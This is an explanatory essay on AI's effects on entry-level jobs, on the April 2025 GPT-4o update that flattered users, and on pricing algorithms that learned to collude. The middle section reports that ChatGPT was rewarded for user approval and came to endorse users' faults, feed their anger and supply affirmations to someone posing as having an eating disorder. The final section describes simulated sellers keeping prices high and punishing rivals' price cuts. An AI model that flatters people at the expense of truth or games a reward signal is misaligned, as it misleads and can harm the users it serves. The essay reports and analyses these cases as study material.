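Programmers adopted AI early, so their work shows what happens after adoption. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion, so users may have gained even less than the increase in releases suggests.

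A gap of this size can arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. A 180% increase means coding 2.8 times as fast, which cuts the 36 hours to about 13. The release now takes about 77 hours, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 56% more, because the other 64 hours would remain.

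A model that reliably reviews and tests code would also shorten the 64 hours in this example, so the 30% is not a permanent limit. But anyone who forecasts jobs from coding speed alone would greatly overestimate the effect.

### What the Stanford study measured

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

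They had to decide which jobs are exposed to AI. For this they mainly used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the model could do this by itself, and half if it would need extra software. In simplified form:

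*exposure = (direct tasks + ½ × tasks needing extra software) / all tasks*

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight are exposed directly and six with extra software, scores 11/20, or 0.55. The researchers ranked occupations by this score and divided them into five groups. A high score means that AI could speed up the work, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Employers won't necessarily need fewer people, since cheaper work can also attract more customers.

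The headline figure compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. From a starting level of 100, that is 89 against 110, so the researchers report that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

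Almost half of the 19% gap comes from job growth elsewhere that the exposed occupations did not match, so the figure does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, while employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. In the exposed occupations, employment among workers aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%.

Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and are absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The researchers suggest that language models are good at knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job. Base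 pay has hardly changed.

The 2015 agenda included a question about the wages of less skilled workers. So far the change has mostly been in hiring rather than wages, and many of the affected occupations usually require a degree.

### Weak points in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge problems with their study, the most serious of which is that exposed occupations employ far more graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

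Employment trends in the exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed group, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

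ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree well for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The survey is not a perfect check, though, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the responses in 2024.

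Interest rates are another possible explanation, because they started rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis that blames AI "flawed". The Stanford team found that adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, and that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the team's measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

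### Remote work as the rival explanation

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because it affects largely the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

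Remote work can make beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from their colleagues. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, exposure two standard deviations higher in either case predicted that junior workers' share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found less junior hiring at firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

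The timing favours their explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work rather than AI.

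Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on the ADP payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The results probably differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified junior workers by role and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified them by age.

Occupations rank similarly on exposure to AI and on suitability for remote work, so separating the two explanations depends on the few that rank high on one and low on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed. The Stanford team found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in exposed jobs even among occupations that cannot be done remotely, which is their best evidence that remote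 work is not the whole explanation.

The causes may also be connected. A firm that has moved its work online has already divided it into written instructions and digital files, which makes the work easier to give to an AI system. If remote work made AI easier to adopt in this way, there may be no clear way to attribute the decline to one or the other.

### Unemployed graduates and Danish records

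If employers had stopped hiring beginners on a large scale, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the monthly government survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers.

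The unemployment rate for recent US college graduates was 7.3%, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of the previous four summers. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points, and still found no significant increase. Recent graduates had not done significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

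A finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out a moderate one. If the survey reached 1,000 such graduates in a summer, a rate of 7.3% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a true rise of one point could easily go unnoticed. Fairlie and Wu also warn that if AI use at work keeps growing, graduates from 2027 onwards could be affected more than those of 2026.

The best data on who uses AI come from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. Effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average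 effects larger than 2%. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict labour laws probably don't explain the small effects.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as the Stanford team did. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than others had. This is a strong objection to the simplest account, in which a firm buys AI and then stops hiring juniors.

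Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't would miss two ways AI might reduce entry-level jobs. A firm may hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, even if it hasn't bought any AI yet. Or an adopter may win customers from a competitor without AI, and the jobs then disappear at the competitor. The records also end in 2024, before the models with the longest time horizons existed.

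### How the studies could all be right

A hypothetical bank used to hire ten junior analysts a year and now hires eight. Its managers work from home three days a week, find beginners hard to train, and expect software to write first drafts soon. The two people it would once have hired find work in hospital administration.

In this story, payroll records show fewer young people in an exposed occupation, as in the Stanford study. The unemployment rate doesn't move because both people have jobs, which agrees with Fairlie and Wu. Infobae reports that Fairlie and Wu give a similar explanation, that payroll data count the jobs in a field, whereas unemployment also depends on how many people want those jobs. A statistical comparison could attribute the change to remote work, as Lambert and Schindler's does. If the bank has not yet introduced a chatbot, the decline will not show up among adopters,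 which matches the Danish result.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. The two applicants could still be worse off, because an administrative job may pay less or teach them less, and the unemployment rate doesn't measure either. If graduates started taking many more jobs that don't require a degree, the payroll study's interpretation would become more plausible.

Freelance markets show AI's effects sooner because clients can stop buying at short notice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, but demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. AI has therefore already shifted work from some people to others, even if its effect on total employment is still too small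 to detect.

Forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Measurements so far do not show an effect as large as Amodei predicted, though his five years are not over. Economists can now describe recent changes within months, but they still can't say whether the changes over the next ten years will be large or small.

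### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect most of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, since both changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They treat the invention of better methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. Invention can be fast, but the later stages depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

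Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and retrained workers around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar reorganisation, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

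They distrust capability tests as a guide to employment because passing a test is different from doing the job. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The coding results fit this well, since AI sped up the part of the job that is easiest to measure.

Critics point out that people took up chatbots faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people use them only a little, citing a 2024 estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in the United States. The Danish survey offers some support for both sides. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and offered training, 93% of workers had used them at work, but only 28% did so daily.

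### Why adoption might go faster

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, answered them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that people use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it officially, even in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The lawyers who cited invented cases support his point, as does the Danish finding that about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor supplied tools. Factory workers could not have adopted electricity this way, because they could not supply the generators themselves.

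Adopting AI may also require less reorganisation as the systems improve. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system could use the same email and spreadsheets as the staff. It could also help plan any reorganisation that was still needed. On this view, adoption is slow partly because today's systems are not yet good enough, so its current pace is a poor guide to how quickly later systems will be adopted.

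Alexander's more far-reaching argument is that AI might speed up AI research. A few companies could then build far more capable systems while most employers were still deciding whether to buy the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capabilities can advance so far ahead of adoption, since developers learn much of what they need from seeing systems fail in real organisations. This disagreement can't be settled with employment data, because it concerns what happens inside a handful of laboratories.

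An average can also hide the places where adoption matters most. The Census figure gives a bakery and a national bank the same weight. The Pentagon's use of Claude in military operations did not depend on small firms adopting AI. If AI reaches powerful institutions early, slow adoption elsewhere does little to protect people from how those institutions use it.

AI's reach therefore widens with its capability, but not in proportion to it. More firms use AI than before, and they appear to use it more heavily. Reach also varies a great deal between occupations, so a forecast that adoption will take decades is reasonable for the whole economy but poor for freelance translators.

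### Resilience and the study of use

If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society can correct most harms as they appear, provided that someone monitors for them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it, over policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They also want governments to fund research on how people actually use AI and to require more reporting of its failures. A safety researcher who agreed would spend less time on hypothetical superintelligence and more time studying how AI is used in workplaces such as offices and hospitals.

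AI safety research might study entry-level jobs, where a system that works as specified could still leave society worse off. If AI drafts reports well enough, a firm may sensibly decide to hire fewer beginners. But beginners become the experienced staff who can tell when a draft is wrong. If most firms stop training them, the whole industry may lack competent reviewers in ten years, and no single firm could prevent the shortage alone. Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others, because workers it trains can take their skills to a competitor. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not yet been measured.

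A resilient response could subsidise first jobs, or develop ways to train juniors alongside AI and test those methods in a few firms. If remote work turns out to be the main cause, better supervision of remote staff would help more, and Lambert and Schindler think that problem can be solved. A government that blamed AI too early might tax or restrict it without addressing the actual cause.

Economists are better placed than AI researchers to study hiring, but they depend on AI researchers to measure how exposed jobs are to AI. In the Stanford study, that measure came from GPT-4's ratings of what a language model could do. AI developers also hold the records of how people use their systems, and the Stanford team needed Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations where AI takes over tasks from those where it assists. Safety researchers can improve such measures, for instance by testing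 whether a model completes a junior analyst's tasks reliably enough to replace the analyst.

Good measurement is also useful to people who reject the normal-technology view. Governments can use it to see which harms to correct if adoption is slow, and to get an early warning if adoption suddenly speeds up. That warning would matter even more to those who fear that people could gradually lose their economic influence. The Stanford team publishes its main results every month, and writes in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the goal is to make AI's effects on work measurable, not to declare them settled. Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments need to get better at tracking what AI companies are doing.

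The two sides still disagree about whether monitoring employment is enough. Correcting harms as they appear works if they develop slowly enough to leave time to act. People who think a few laboratories could produce a sudden jump in capability will want safeguards in place beforehand, and won't consider monthly employment data an adequate substitute.

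## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Monthly employment figures are too slow to capture some of AI's effects. Over two days in April 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT talked to the about 500 million people who used it every week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

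OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which tests it had run, and why it had trusted them. Developers rarely disclose this much, so the episode is a good case for examining the claim that a system can pass its tests and still do harm.

### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

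OpenAI admits that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

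### How user ratings entered the reward

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

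The April update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. One can write a simplified version with only two signals:

*reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user rating*

Here *w* is the weight of the main signal. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If *w* is 0.8, the honest answer scores 7.4 overall and the flattering one 5.8, so training favours honesty. If *w* drops to 0.5, the honest answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so training favours flattery. With these invented scores, the switch happens when *w* falls below about 0.57.

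OpenAI believes the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User ratings favour agreement partly because people give them before they can tell whether an answer was good. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can click the thumbs-up at once, but will not learn for months that the plan was bad. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, without improving the answers. Like the vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects, the model was trained to meet a poor substitute for what its makers wanted.

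The thumbs data may not be the whole cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to use thumbs data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and a company that ignored its users' complaints would miss many real faults.

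### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran safety evaluations, which mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. A small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people.

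The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test that could affect the release measured it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody listed sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

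The choice was harder at the time than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that strange models are common during development and that testers find it hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. If a company stopped every release that made somebody uneasy, it might release very little. But in this case, releasing a bad update would do far more harm than delaying a good one. A week's delay to an update of the model's personality would have harmed almost nobody, and the testers could have used that week to find out what was bothering them.

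The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and the test in effect measured whether users liked its answers, so a good result was likely even if those answers were bad for users.

The update therefore passed OpenAI's tests but did not meet its Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that guidance into a test that could block a release. This is strong evidence that passing tests does not protect users. It is weaker evidence that a system can do harm while meeting everything its designers asked for, because this update did not do what its designers had asked for in writing.

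### Three levels of evaluation

Eighteen months earlier, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had warned in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that developers were testing too narrowly. They proposed evaluating AI at three levels. Capability evaluation examines the system itself, mainly what it produces. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens to the people who use it. Systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on larger systems such as society, the economy and the natural environment.

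Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the false statements depends on who is reading and how the product presents them, so researchers have to study people. Whether public trust in the news declines depends on other things too, such as whether fact-checkers exist. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested only capability.

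One can sort OpenAI's checks in the same way:

| Level | What OpenAI checked before release | What a check for flattery might do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and safety | Describe quarrels in which the user is at fault, and count how often the model takes the user's side |
| Human interaction | Whether users liked the model, and how it felt to expert testers | Follow users for some weeks and see whether the advice served them well |
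| Systemic impact | Nothing that its accounts mention | Look for changes across a population, such as fewer people consulting friends or doctors |

Capability testing, the first level, would have revealed the behaviour, because counting how often a model endorses bad plans requires only a list of bad plans and no volunteers. OpenAI had not included such a count in its release tests. The expert testers, who interacted with the model themselves, did notice slight signs of the behaviour.

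The harm belongs to the second level because it depends on how the user responds, and a flattering answer doesn't harm someone who dismisses it. The A/B test included people, but it recorded whether they approved of the answers, not how the answers affected them. Including people in a test is therefore not enough if the test doesn't measure those effects.

OpenAI withdrew the update before much could be observed at the third level. But Weidinger and colleagues observe that an effect can be important across a society even when it is too small to detect in individual users. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users asked about a quarrel, and flattery stopped one in twenty of them from apologising. Then 250,000 people would not have apologised, and each would probably have thought the advice was good.

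### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran tests at both of the first two levels. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of what people had done or planned to do. Their measure was the share of clear verdicts that went the user's way:

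*endorsement rate = answers that affirm / (answers that affirm + answers that do not)*

Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

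In a second set of statements, about harmful or dishonest acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47% among answers that gave a clear verdict. For the typical model, only 1,432 of 6,560 answers did, so a model that avoided taking sides most of the time could still score high. The Reddit community is also one group with its own norms, although the result held when the researchers used paid raters instead.

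The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up either to take their side or to challenge them. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had been challenged, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

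When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It also did not matter whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system. Persuasion experiments usually test whether a model can change someone's mind, but here the model influenced people by agreeing with what they already believed.

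Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its mistake, since a company that trains on such ratings will get more flattery. It also means a competitor could gain users by leaving the flattery in.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, since participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, in which case the critical chatbot gave them the worse advice. The researchers also measured intentions soon after the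 conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or whether the quarrels ended differently.

### Loneliness, dependence and a chatbot that helped

Flattery is one reason people might come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied such reliance in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. According to OpenAI, the aim was to find out whether such features affect loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

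The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it, and those who used it more did worse. Newspapers widely reported this as a sign that ChatGPT makes people lonely, but the trial cannot show that it does. Someone who loses a friend in the second week may feel lonelier by the fourth and also talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not account for changes like this during the trial.

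The trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and four weeks is too short to detect a slow change in someone's friendships. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for mental health treatment, did make that comparison. Michael Heinz and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms improved significantly more in the Therabot group, where participants with depression saw their symptoms fall by about half on average.

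People on a waiting list receive no attention, so some of the benefit may come from having anything to talk to. Therabot was also very different from the April version of GPT-4o. Therabot's developers had trained it on conversations written for therapy, and staff monitored the messages in case someone was in danger. The result shows that a language model can help people with serious problems under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a general chatbot that nobody supervises, but it is a reason not to treat every emotional conversation with a machine as a harm to prevent, especially since many people cannot get a human therapist.

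### What 0.15% of users means

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users were in serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. More than 800 million people were using it weekly by then:

*800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000*

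The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same calculation, and also calculates that the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania amount to 560,000 people. Another figure is that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups can overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some people more than once.

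The 1.2 million are people in distress, but the figure is not evidence that ChatGPT harmed any of them. ChatGPT has so many users that many will be suicidal in any given week, whatever the chatbot does. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year.

The count is also inexact. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more people wrongly than correctly, as in the earlier example of mass surveillance. A small error in the system that reads the conversations could therefore greatly inflate the estimate. But the estimate leaves out people who hide their intentions.

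To estimate the number of people harmed, one would also need to know what share of people in distress get a bad answer and what share of those people are made worse off by it. If both were 1%, then 120 people a week would be worse off, or more than 6,000 a year. If good answers helped 1% of the others, nearly 12,000 people a week would be better off. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. They show that at this scale a model can answer 99% of people well and still seriously harm thousands a year, and that a developer who makes the model refuse all such conversations could take help away from many more.

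### What OpenAI changed

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. It also acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main concern of its safety work.

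In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. It had found that these models apply safety rules more consistently. Its other plans included stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians before its October update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. On conversations that suggested emotional reliance, the share rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

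These results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and reported the scores. The clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% partly reflects which professional opinions OpenAI chose. The tests also assess only the model's capability. They show that it now encourages people to see their friends, but they don't measure whether people do so.

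Users' attachment to GPT-4o made it harder for OpenAI to retire the model. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested, some as if they had lost a friend, that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. This complicates the claim that the use of AI becomes hard to reverse. OpenAI could undo a four-day-old update in about 24 hours because it controlled every copy, but it took six months to retire a model that people had grown used to.

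### Lawsuits and new laws

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, and that OpenAI designed it to keep him engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility and argued that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

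Each of these cases depends on what caused one person's death or illness. An average effect from an experiment can't establish that, and neither can a figure such as 0.15%. The conversation records are better evidence, since they show what the model wrote and when. But courts may never rule on causation. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed to settle similar suits by several families, and those cases ended without a finding on it.

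A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. A California law in force from January 2026 has similar rules, but also requires companies to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Its definition of a companion chatbot is arguably broad enough to cover ChatGPT.

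The crisis procedures address the most urgent danger, but the reminders will probably do little about sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that a flattering reply came from an AI system trusted it less but were influenced just as much. They propose that regulators require an audit of a model's behaviour before release, using measures such as their endorsement rate. Neither state's law requires this. Such an audit would have cost OpenAI little in April 2025, and because the requirement would apply to every developer, none could gain users by skipping it. Legislators would still have to decide how often a good adviser should disagree, and a model trained to meet a quota of disagreement could be as unhelpful as one that flatters.

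## Pricing algorithms and the gradual loss of human influence

Pricing software can do harm while working exactly as its owner asked, unlike the ChatGPT update that flattered users. A seller tells the software to maximize profit, it does so, and the customers who pay the resulting prices have no say in that goal.

Economists fear collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the level that competition would produce. People find it hard to collude without talking to each other, and competition law mostly targets that communication, but pricing algorithms may be able to collude without communicating.

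### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a simple learning program. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them how demand worked or that cooperation was possible.

Each program keeps a table of scores, with one score for every combination of the two prices from the last round and the price it might charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. A round then goes like this:

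- Each program looks up the last pair of prices and picks its next price. Early on it picks almost at random. Later it nearly always takes the price with the highest score.
- Simulated customers decide what to buy, and each program receives its profit.
- Each program updates the score of the price it has just charged.

The update follows this rule:

*new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next)*

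Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95. If the old score is 500, the profit is 34 and the best score available next is 520, the new score is about 504. A price that brings in little immediate profit can therefore still earn a high score if it leads to higher profits later.

The programs continued until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 such sessions for each setting. They measured the result as a share of the possible collusive gain:

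*Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

Across the settings, the programs captured 70% to 90% of the possible gain in profit, and 85% in the main experiment. On this scale, 0% means full competition and 100% means that the two sellers earn as much as a single owner of both could. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early experiments with human sellers often found silent collusion in pairs but almost never in groups of four, although some later ones found more.

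High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program might have missed a more profitable lower price. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and recorded the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the other cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, a response economists call punishment. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less profit overall.

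The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment work. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish anyone, and they priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers lowered the weight on future profit to 0.35, the programs' share of the collusive gain dropped to 16%.

### Why a price cut does not pay

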